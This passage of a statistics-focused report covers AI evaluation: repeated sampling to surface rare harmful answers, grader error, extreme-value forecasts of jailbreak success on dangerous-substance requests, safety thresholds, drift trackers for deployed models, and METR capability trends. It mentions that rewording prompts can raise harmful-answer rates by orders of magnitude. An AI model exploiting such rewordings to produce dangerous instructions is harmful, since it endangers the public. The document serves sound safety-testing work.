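| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models can also change with more attempts. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 attempts each.

The average rate of unsafe answers does not show this growth. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, on Qwen 2.5 7B. With five answers per prompt, 7.50% of answers were unsafe, and with 150, 7.54% were. Over the same increase, the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the average rate, but they missed about half of the prompts that produced an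 unsafe answer when each was run 150 times.

An evaluator can look for those prompts without repeating every prompt equally often. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a simple model on the wording of the prompts and the results of the first five attempts, then used it to rank the prompts that had produced no failures so far. The top 10% contained 25% of the failures that appeared later for Qwen, and 19% for Gemma 3n E4B. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked almost as well for Qwen. Both methods deliberately select prompts that are riskier than average, so the failure rate on those prompts can't be used to estimate the rate in normal use.

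### Graders' mistakes add up too

If a test fails a prompt when any one of many answers is flagged as harmful, a single mistake by the grader is enough to fail it. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the grader wrongly flags one answer in 10,000. After 10,000 answers to each prompt, about 63% of the prompts will have at least one flag.

The grader's mistakes can't explain all of Angell and colleagues' results. It flagged at least one of Olmo-3-7B's answers on only 17.9% of requests, so if its mistakes were spread evenly over the requests, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. Mistakes could be more common on other models' answers, especially where a model discusses a dangerous subject before refusing.

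Graders are much less accurate on difficult answers. In Broadwater and Broadwater's study, one of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand without seeing the grader's labels, and agreed with the grader on 80% of them. The published figures imply that the grader wrongly flagged 17 of 104 acceptable answers and missed 23 of 96 unsafe ones. Nearly half of this sample was unsafe, whereas the grader flagged only about 7.5% of all answers, so the sample must have contained an unusual number of difficult cases.

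Larsen isolated the grader's inconsistency by looking at requests for which a model gave exactly the same answer all five times at temperature 0. Qwen 2.5 7B did this for 154 requests, and the grader gave mixed labels for 9 of them (5.8%). For Llama 3.1 8B, the grader gave mixed labels for only 1 of 643 such requests.

When failures are rare, false alarms are fairly easy to correct because people can read every flagged answer. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among thousands of unflagged answers. They also make a clean result weaker evidence that failures are rare. If a grader catches 76% of unsafe answers, as in the 200-answer sample, the upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ clean runs is about $3/(0.76n)$, or $3.9/n$, instead of $3/n$.

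### Forecasting failures before they occur

No evaluator can run billions of prompts before a release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set would be to produce a harmful answer. They measured this probability, $p$, for each test prompt instead of recording only whether the answer was harmful. A prompt with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and one with 1 in a billion both look safe in a single attempt, but the first suggests that worse prompts exist.

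The method converts each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and disasters, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Here $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Jones and colleagues fitted this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to rarer prompts.

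Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least $10^{-4}$ and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-3}$. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from −4 to −3, and on the straight line it keeps shrinking by a quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about $10^{-2.25}$, or 0.6%, the worst of 100,000 about 2%, and the worst of a million about 5%.

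The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. In most tests they used the probability that the model would produce one particular text, which they could calculate without repeated sampling. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Over a wider set of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were off by no more than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

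A smaller experiment sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a forecast is accurate only if the line stays straight well beyond the test data and the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. A type of prompt that occurs once in a million prompts will probably be absent from a test of 1,000 but present in a deployment of a billion, and no line fitted to the other prompts can predict its effect.

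They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by 1.8 orders of magnitude in an example chosen to show a large error. Such errors are dangerous because they understate the risk. When the original study's forecasts were wrong, they were usually too high. To explain both kinds of error, Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that random noise in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high, while a missing type of prompt makes it too low.

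Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only increases in the number of prompts, up to 1,000-fold, and not changes in the kind of prompt. Attackers who learn from failed attempts will send different prompts from those in the test. Angell and colleagues found that small, harmless-looking rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

The forecast is therefore more useful as a warning than as evidence that a system is safe. If it predicts that one of next month's prompts will reliably produce dangerous instructions, the developer has a good reason to investigate before that happens.

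### Choosing a summary for a safety threshold

A developer or regulator who sets a safety threshold has to decide which measure it applies to. The average rate suits harms that add up, such as bad financial advice, because multiplying it by the number of uses gives the expected number of cases. It is a poor choice when a single success causes most of the damage. For example, a person looking for instructions to make a weapon needs only one good answer, so the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts (pass@k, applied to harm) is closer to the real risk.

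Because pass@k rises with $k$, the threshold has to specify the number of attempts. If the rule were "no failures observed", a developer could improve its chance of passing by running fewer tests.

Requiring an upper bound reverses this incentive. If a system must be shown to have a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, five clean runs are not enough, because they only show that the rate is below 45%. It takes about 300 clean runs to meet the requirement. AISI publishes the number of attempts alongside the number of completions, so readers can calculate such bounds themselves, which they couldn't do from a percentage alone.

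A strict bound blocks some acceptable systems. Suppose the limit is 1% and a system misbehaves in only 0.1% of runs. If the rule allows no failures in 300 runs, this system will be blocked about a quarter of the time. Longer tests can allow a few failures without becoming less strict on systems at the limit:

| Runs | Failures allowed | Chance that a system with a 1% rate passes | Chance that a system with a 0.1% rate is blocked |
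|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 5% | 26% |
| 475 | 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 630 | 2 | 5% | 3% |
| 775 | 3 | 5% | 1% |

With a fixed number of runs, reducing one kind of test error increases the other. Allowing one failure in 300 runs would cut false alarms from 26% to 4%, but a system at the 1% limit would then pass 20% of the time. That may be acceptable for a mistake that customers can report and reverse. A developer should accept many more false alarms when a single failure could kill people, since a false alarm usually leads to a delay and another round of tests.

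Passing a test with no failures is weaker evidence of safety when a developer tests several checkpoints and releases one that passes. If ten checkpoints each misbehave in 1% of runs, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will get through 300 runs without a failure. The developer can reduce this risk by testing the chosen checkpoint on 300 new runs, which it has only about a 5% chance of passing.

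## Telling a real change in a deployed system from noise

A deployed system can change whenever the provider updates the model, the harness or the servers. Users often find out late, and they complain about changes that never happened, because a few unlucky answers in a row look like a fault. Evaluators try to tell real changes from noise by repeating the same tests over weeks or months.

### Changed behaviour or lost ability

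In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between the two versions. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so chance can't explain it.

Critics objected that the test showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability, and the paper's own figures support them. The June version answered "composite" to 98.7% of the questions, so it got nearly all the composite numbers right and nearly all the primes wrong. It scored about 50% because half of the numbers were prime. On a test with 900 composites and 100 primes, the same behaviour would have scored about 90%.

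The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The March version did so and wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote 4. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the 33-point fall came from the June version not following the instruction.

A second test shows a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy numbers" lie in a short interval, which takes several steps of simple arithmetic to check. When told to work step by step, GPT-4 scored 83.6% in March and 35.2% in June. But that instruction had added 56.6 points in March and only 3.2 in June, which implies that without it the score was, if anything, slightly higher in June (32.0%) than in March (27.0%).

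GPT-3.5's accuracy on the prime numbers changed in the opposite direction, rising from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March version tended to write "No" first and then reason its way to the correct answer, but the scoring ignored that later answer. The June version gave its reasoning first.

A company whose product depended on the March behaviour would have had a real problem in June whether the model had lost an ability or only changed its behaviour. The remedy would differ, because a new prompt can restore a behaviour but not a lost ability. An evaluator who sees a large fall in scores after an update should try a few other prompts before concluding that the model has become worse at the task.

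### Good and bad hours

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that the provider had deliberately made different. Many users suspect that even a fixed version gets worse at busy times, when the provider might save computing power. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance and Its Implications*, tested this with a fixed version of GPT-4o. They gave it the same multiple-choice physics problem ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025 and collected 6,930 answers. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the average score was 0.632, with a standard deviation of 0.260.

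They found no drift, which is informative because they had enough answers to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a steady change of about 0.03 over the three months.

Their main finding is that performance follows daily and weekly rhythms, which account for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages. They used Fourier analysis, which splits a series of measurements into regular waves of different frequencies and measures each wave's strength. Six waves were statistically significant, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours.

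The threshold was too low for a search across 87 frequencies. Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled the measurements 1,000 times, which destroys any rhythm, and set the threshold at each frequency to the strength that only 5% of the shuffled series exceeded there. Four or five frequencies would therefore be expected to pass by chance. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass about 27% of the time with no rhythm present. Neighbouring frequencies are related, and two of the six that passed (7.3 and 5.5 days) are neighbours, so the result is even less surprising. A suitable threshold would have been the strength that only 5% of the same shuffled series exceed at any of the 87 frequencies.

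A second check needs no Fourier analysis. If the model's average never changed and the answers were independent, the averages of ten answers would have a standard deviation of

$$\frac{0.260}{\sqrt{10}} = 0.082$$

The published strengths of the six waves and their 20.3% share of the variance imply that the standard deviation of the averages was 0.083. If a fifth of the variance had come from real changes over time, it should have been about 0.091. With some 700 averages, the estimate is accurate to within a few thousandths, so the data contradict a real share of 20%. A smaller rhythm is still possible, in which the model's true average could vary over time with a standard deviation of up to about 0.03.

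Pure noise also contains waves of every frequency. Any six of the 87 frequencies would hold about 7% of its variance on average, and the six strongest would hold more. (The wave heights in the paper imply a share of only about 10%, since a wave of amplitude $A$ has a variance of $A^2/2$.)

The periods don't fit a daily rhythm well either. Tschisgale and Wulff explain the missing 24-hour peak by a daily rhythm that changes over the week. Such a rhythm would produce peaks at 21 and 28 hours, but they found peaks at 21 and 30.9 hours. They attribute the 9.6-hour peak to a weekly change in a 12-hour wave, but this would produce peaks at 11.2 and 12.9 hours, not the 9.2 and 10.6 hours in the paper.

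A stronger test would fit the waves to the first six weeks and check whether they predict the next six, since a real rhythm should continue. It would also use more than one problem and repeat the test on a model hosted on a private machine, as Tschisgale and Wulff suggest. They don't claim to have shown that server load causes the pattern. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, Anthropic denies ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its engineers' remark about success rates varying with the time of day was anecdotal.

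The study's advice to spread measurements evenly over one or more full weeks is still sensible, because runs on the same day can share an error.

### Rankings that change overnight

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) repeats a broader test of just over 100 everyday tasks, such as naming a bird in a photograph or decoding a word. The test is scheduled for 2 a.m. every day, though some expensive models run less often. A complete run on all 16 models costs less than $50.

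Between 17 and 31 August 2026, every model's score fluctuated. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 72%, with Sol ahead on 17 August and GPT-5.5 ahead on 23 and 26 August. No model showed a consistent trend, but Cummins-Mburu and colleagues take the fluctuations as a sign that models "may both progress and degrade post-deployment".

Run noise is enough to explain the changes in ranking. Under the Beta distribution from the 500-task example, the standard deviation at these success rates is about 3 points for one run of about 100 tasks and about 4.4 points for the difference between two models. If the true averages stayed at 73% and 72%, the weaker model would still come out ahead on about 40% of days.

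The two DeepSeek models' scores fluctuated most. These models can't process images, so they attempted only the 35 text tasks, which makes their scores noisier than scores on 100 tasks. At their success rates, the standard deviation would be over 4 points even if the models hadn't changed.

A second run each day would help show whether the daily changes are more than noise. It would double the cost to about $100 a day, which is still cheap for a public tracker of 16 models.

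The strongest evidence of a real change comes from a trial in late July, outside the two-week period, in which GPT-5.6 Sol's performance seemed to worsen within days. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues link this to changes that OpenAI reported on 29 July. A fall that coincides with a known change is more credible than the same fall on an arbitrary date, unless the evaluator searched for a matching announcement after every bad day.

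### A tracker with fifty tasks a day

Marginlab runs a public tracker of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Every day it gives the agent 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of difficult software problems. In late January 2026, users of the programming forum Hacker News discussed the tracker's report that performance had dropped by about 4% over the previous month, a statistically significant change.

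A single day's score is almost useless for telling a real change from noise. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change has to exceed about 13.8 points to be significant with 50 tasks. An agent that normally solves 58% of the tasks will solve half or fewer by chance about one day in six. In a Hacker News comment, someone who appears to be the tracker's maker agreed that the daily intervals are too wide to be very useful and pointed to the weekly figures.

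The monthly drop is harder to judge. Consider a fall from 58% to 54% over 655 runs. Treating the 58% as exact gives

$$z = \frac{0.58-0.54}{\sqrt{0.58\times 0.42/655}} \approx 2.1$$

which is just significant at the 5% level. However, the baseline is also a measurement. If it rests on another 655 runs, the variance of the difference is twice as large and $z$ falls to about 1.5, which is not significant. One of the commenters objected that the tracker seemed to ignore the error in its baseline.

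This correction may go too far. The tracker calculates its intervals as if every run were an independent coin flip and each day brought new tasks. If the tracker uses the same 50 tasks every day, the task noise cancels, and by Wang's rule of thumb $z$ returns to about 2.1. Without the results on individual tasks, a reader can't tell which value of $z$ is more accurate.

A commenter who identified himself as a co-author of the original SWE-bench suggested using 300 tasks and running them 5 or 10 times a day, which is 30 to 60 times the tracker's existing 50 daily runs. The tracker's maker estimated that those 50 runs would cost $100 to $150 a day at normal prices, so the larger test would cost at least $3,000 a day.

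The same commenter listed overloaded servers among the random causes of variation. Others replied that a tracker should measure this effect, because users get the worse answers too. Both are partly right. If a tracker runs at a fixed hour, its results don't separate the conditions at that hour from the overall quality of the service. Spreading its 50 tasks over the day measures what an average user gets.

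Another commenter suggested also testing Sonnet 4.5, because users suspected that Anthropic was substituting it for the more expensive Opus 4.5 when capacity was short. Sonnet's score would show how far the published score would fall if they were right. He argued that occasional substitution would make the score drop suddenly and then jump back up, whereas the published scores drifted irregularly.

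An open model on a private server would be a useful control. Its true success rate shouldn't change, so if it and the deployed system both score badly on the same day, the problem is probably in the test. The control has to run in the same test environment. It also needs as many runs as the deployed system, or noise in its own scores will hide problems with the test.

None of this prevents a provider from recognising the daily requests and treating them better. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence that Anthropic does so, but a tracker with public tasks can't rule it out.

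### How long a window to use

A longer window reduces noise but dilutes short faults. Suppose a daily score has a standard deviation of $s$ and a fault lowers the true success rate by $\delta$ points for $d$ days. In an average over $w$ days that includes the whole fault, the score moves by $\delta d/w$ and the standard error is $s/\sqrt{w}$. In standard errors, the fault therefore measures

$$z = \frac{\delta\, d}{s\sqrt{w}}$$

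This is largest when $w = d$, so the best window is as long as the fault itself. Here are the results for 50 tasks a day and an exactly known baseline of 58%:

| Window | Standard error | Two-day fault of 20 points | Lasting fall of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7.0 points | 2.9 standard errors | 0.6 standard errors |
| 2 days | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 7 days | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 14 days | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
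| 30 days | 1.3 | 1.0 | 3.1 |

A monthly average moves by only 1.3 points because of a two-day fault of 20 points, and nobody would notice. A daily or weekly score, on the other hand, will usually miss a lasting fall of 4 points. Detecting that fall with 80% power takes

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.58 \times 0.42}{0.04^2} \approx 1{,}194 \text{ runs}$$

or about 24 days. If the baseline is no better measured than the new level, it takes twice as long.

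In the January case, an engineer from the Claude Code team wrote in the Hacker News discussion that the company had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. This confirms that something was wrong, but a two-day fault could hardly have lowered a monthly average by 4 points, because it would have had to lower the agent's score by about 60 points on each of those days.

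Other measurements can reveal a change sooner than the success rate does. The Marginlab tracker also records tool calls, tokens and running time, which vary on a continuous scale and so contain more information per run than a pass or a fail. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-4's answers shrank from hundreds of characters to four, a change that would have been noticeable from a handful of answers. Such measurements show that the system behaves differently, but the evaluator still has to find out whether it is worse.

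### Control charts and cumulative sums

Someone who checks a tracker every day runs a new test every day. At the usual 5% significance level, an unchanged system will set off a false alarm every 20 days on average, or about 18 times a year. Checking weekly and monthly figures as well adds more false alarms.

Factories have the same problem when they check whether a machine is still working properly. In the 1920s the engineer Walter Shewhart developed the control chart, which plots each measurement against limits three standard deviations above and below the usual level. A measurement outside the limits triggers an alarm. If the measurements are normally distributed, a false alarm occurs about once in 370 checks, or about once a year for a daily score.

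With 50 tasks a day and a baseline of 58%, the chart's lower limit is 37%. A fault that causes a 20-point drop has about a 45% chance of setting off the alarm on any given day and about a 70% chance over two days. The chart is bad at detecting small changes because it uses only one day's result at a time. After a lasting drop of 4 points, the alarm takes about four months on average to go off.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls until they become conspicuous. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954. Each day, the evaluator updates

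$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + (\mu_0 - x_t) - k\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the day's score, $\mu_0$ is the baseline and $k$ is an allowance, usually half the fall the evaluator wants to detect. The sum grows when a score is more than $k$ points below the baseline and shrinks otherwise, but never goes below zero, so a long run of good scores can't offset a later fall. The sum triggers an alarm when it exceeds a threshold $h$.

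For a fall of 4 points, the allowance is 2. Five days could look like this:

| Day | Score | Shortfall from 58% | After the allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 4 | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | 60% | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 8 | +6 | 6 |
| 4 | 52% | 6 | +4 | 10 |
| 5 | 56% | 2 | 0 | 10 |

With a threshold of 50 points, a standard approximation gives one false alarm in a little under two years. A lasting fall of 4 points triggers an alarm after 23 days on average. The lower limit of the control chart has about the same rate of false alarms but takes about 120 days to detect the same fall.

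The sum also gives a rough date for the change, since the fall probably began soon after the sum was last at zero. The evaluator can compare that date with the provider's release notes.

However, this CUSUM would usually miss the two-day fault of 20 points, which adds only about 36 points to the sum. Both methods use the same daily scores, so running them together requires no extra data and can detect both large, short faults and small, lasting ones.

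Both methods depend on the baseline, the CUSUM especially. If the true level is 58% but the evaluator believes it is 60%, an unchanged system falls short by 2 points on an average day. That uses up the whole allowance, and false alarms come about every ten weeks instead of every two years. An error of this size is easy to make, since a baseline from two weeks of 50 tasks a day has a standard error of 1.9 points. An evaluator should collect the baseline for at least a month or two before trusting the alarms, ideally over a period with no known updates.

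The limits also have to reflect how much the daily scores vary. The coin-flip formula makes them too narrow if runs on the same day share an error, and too wide if the tasks are the same every day. A few weeks of daily scores provide a direct estimate of the variation.

### Real faults that the evaluations missed

Anthropic has published two accounts of faults that made Claude worse for some users. Both show how the methods above can miss a real fault.

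The first concerns August and September 2025. According to Anthropic, a bug introduced on 5 August sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August, and a change in how it distributed traffic made things worse from 29 August. InfoQ (2025) reports that the first bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. One of the later bugs corrupted the output of several models for three days to just over a week, and the other affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. An unofficial copy of *A postmortem of three recent issues* dates the first fixes to 2–4 September and the last to 12–18 September.

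No affordable benchmark would have detected the first bug in its early weeks. Suppose each task takes one request and every misdirected request fails. A score of 58% would then fall by less than half a point, and detecting that drop at 50 tasks a day would take almost five years. With 16% of requests misdirected, the score would fall by 9 points. A tracker could detect that within a week if the problem lasted that long, but the rate peaked at 16% in a single hour.

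Coding agents may have been affected more than this suggests, because one task takes many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, 21% of tasks with 30 requests would include at least one bad answer. But an agent can often recover from one bad answer, so the effect on the success rate could be much smaller.

The faults also differed between users and hardware platforms. Anthropic describes the resulting reports as confusing and contradictory, because many users had problems while others noticed nothing. An average over all users would hide these differences. Comparing success rates by platform would reveal them sooner, but each group would contain fewer runs.

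The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers March and April 2026. It traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, while the API, through which other companies' software uses the models, was unaffected:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
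| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

Neither the company's internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. The reasons differed between changes, and running the same tests more times would have helped with at most one of them.

The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic tested the lower reasoning effort before introducing it and found only slightly worse results on most tasks and much shorter waiting times. The company accepted that tradeoff, and users quickly reported that the product felt less intelligent. The evaluation may have been accurate for its own tasks, and the company's mistake may have been to give too little weight to a small loss or to test on tasks that didn't match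 users' work well enough.

The deletion bug affected only sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when the user returned, but the software kept clearing it at every later step, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. A benchmark that runs every task without a break never leaves a session idle, so it wouldn't trigger the bug however many times it was run. An evaluator can find this kind of fault only by including realistic interruptions in the tests.

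Weeks of internal testing showed no decline in quality from the instruction to keep answers short. According to InfoQ (2026), the instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers. Broader tests during the investigation found a 3% drop in quality for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The earlier tests probably lacked the kinds of task on which quality fell, though they could also have missed a drop this small by using too few runs. If the 3% means 3 percentage points, detecting it with 80% power takes about 2,100 attempts by each version on the same tasks, or just over four passes through a 500-task benchmark.

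An outside tracker running 50 tasks a day would have had little chance of detecting the last change, because over its four days the standard error would have been 3.5 points, more than the drop itself. Over the 34 days of the first change, the same tracker could have detected a drop of about 3.4 points with 80% power, if its tasks were sensitive to reasoning effort.

### Complaints as evidence

Users noticed these faults before they showed up in evaluations. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post on his blog, Willison (2026) concludes that the many complaints over those two months had a real basis. Users have an advantage over a benchmark because there are many of them and they try far more kinds of work.

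Users' impressions are also biased. One Hacker News commenter pointed out that people tend to treat the best results they have seen as normal and everything else as decline. Someone who has two lucky weeks with a new model will feel that it got worse in the third, even if nothing changed. Users also move on to harder tasks as their projects grow. Complaints are therefore useful for finding where to look, but they are a poor way to estimate how large a fault is or whether one exists.

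The best way to check a suspected change is to run the old and new versions side by side, on the same tasks and in the same week. This paired comparison avoids differences in traffic or test machines between dates, but it requires access to the old version. Providers often keep dated versions of a model available for a while, and users can reinstall an older version of a harness such as Claude Code. If the old harness with the current model restores the earlier success rate, the new harness caused the drop. If it doesn't, the evaluator should look next at the model or its servers, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

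The comparison also needs new runs, because the days that set off the alarm stood out for their low scores.

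## Estimating trends in capability and risk over months and years

Estimating a trend over several years means measuring how fast the best AI systems improve as new ones replace old ones. This differs from tracking one deployed system, where the aim is to detect changes in a success rate that should stay the same. A fixed benchmark is useful for measuring long-term improvement only for a limited time, because early models fail nearly every task and later ones solve nearly every task. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, therefore measures how long a task has to be before a model fails half the time.

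### How METR turns runs into a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not the time the model takes. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from one second to 30 hours. They timed professionals on most of them and had each model attempt each task about eight times.

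They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is 50%. A model with a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 1 would succeed on 80% of attempts at 30-minute tasks and 20% of attempts at eight-hour tasks.

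Kwa and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a three-level bootstrap. They randomly drew families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task, and refitted the curve to the new sample. They did this 10,000 times. Because each sample contains different tasks, the resulting interval covers task noise as well as run noise.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page with its latest measurements, reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Variation between runs can therefore account for at most a third of the variance on these tasks. METR now runs each task six times, and even an unlimited number of runs would reduce the standard error on these tasks by only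 about 4%.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. If the slope is $b$ per day, the horizon doubles every $\ln 2/b$ days. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" treats the slope of the trend as more reliable than any single model's time horizon. If the tasks are easier for AI models than their length suggests, every model's horizon is too long, and the trend line moves up without getting steeper. Even if all the horizons were ten times too long, models would reach any given level only 3.3 doublings later than the line predicts, which is less than two years.

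### Three doubling times from the same data

In January 2026, METR (2026) announced Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks, and published doubling times for three windows:

| Models released since | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | not published | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | not published | 17-fold |

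(The first row uses older estimates for the models from before 2023.)

The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the previous task set and 131 days with the new one, based on mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. A line through just those two models would give a doubling time of about 159 days with the previous tasks and 109 days with the new ones.

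The argument for trusting the slope has a limit, because old models' horizons depend on short tasks and new models' horizons on long ones. A different mix of tasks can therefore move the two ends of the trend line in opposite directions. METR thinks its new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

The January figures also contain a small error. METR (2026) explained in a March post on its modelling assumptions that its software had made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow. Correcting this lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A trend since 2024 covers about eight doublings, and lowering its endpoint by 20% removes a third of a doubling, so the correction probably lengthens the doubling time by only a few percent.

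METR doesn't appear to have published a new table of doubling times since then. In early September 2026, the latest entry on its measurements page was from 8 May. In May, AISI used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 months with Claude Mythos Preview included. Both figures are for the 80% horizon and cover models from o1-preview (September 2024) onwards. They are closer to METR's rate since 2023 than to its rate since 2024, although they describe a more recent period.

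### What a shorter or longer window does

Suppose $n$ models are spread evenly over a window of $T$ years, and their horizons scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of $s$. The standard error of the slope is approximately

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{s\sqrt{12}}{T\sqrt{n}}$$

Halving the time window makes the standard error of the estimated trend about 2.8 times as large, if models are released at the same rate. The release dates are half as spread out, which doubles the standard error, and there are half as many models, which multiplies it by another $\sqrt 2$.

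Take a true doubling time of four months, a new leading model every two months and a scatter of half a doubling:

| Window | Models | Standard error of the slope | Range of doubling times (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 24 | 0.09 doublings per year | 3.8 to 4.2 months |
| 2 years | 12 | 0.25 | 3.4 to 4.8 months |
| 1 year | 6 | 0.72 | 2.7 to 7.5 months |
| 6 months | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 months to no growth at all |

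Running each model more times reduces only the scatter caused by run noise. It doesn't add models to the time window, and a model that really is better than the trend stays above the line however many times METR tests it.

A long window, by contrast, can hide a recent change in the growth rate. Suppose the horizon doubled every eight months for three years and then every four months for one year. A straight line fitted to all four years on a log scale gives a doubling time of 6.9 months. Extending that line predicts 3.3-fold growth over the following year, but at the current rate the horizon would grow eightfold.

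Some period will always look fast, even when the trend is constant, so an analyst who starts the window where the plotted line seems to bend may be fitting noise. In the example with a constant four-month doubling time, fitting each of the four years separately gives, on average, a doubling time of about 3.2 months in the fastest year and 5.3 months in the slowest. A start date chosen from the plot needs support from data that were not used to choose it.

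### Did progress speed up in 2024?

METR's doubling times are shorter when measured over shorter windows, as they would be if progress were really accelerating. Epoch AI reports a similar pattern in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The best score rose 90% faster from April 2024 onwards, going from about 8 points a year to about 15, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024.

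Scores for three models suggest that progress has accelerated, but the size of the acceleration depends on an uncertain early score. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, Gemini 1.5 Pro 132.3 in May 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro 154.0 in November 2025. Scores therefore rose by 5.5 points a year between the first two models and 14.6 points a year between the last two. But GPT-4's interval extends from 114.6 to 132.7. If its true score were 120 and the others were correct, the earlier rate would be 10.3 points a year and the acceleration would be much smaller. Epoch AI also urges caution about scores from before 2023.

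A better test is to compare how well different kinds of curve predict results they weren't fitted to. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight curves to the early part of the data and measured how well each one predicted the later results. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. The study then added one more observation to the early part and repeated the process. Its main criterion, chosen in advance, was the error over the next six months.

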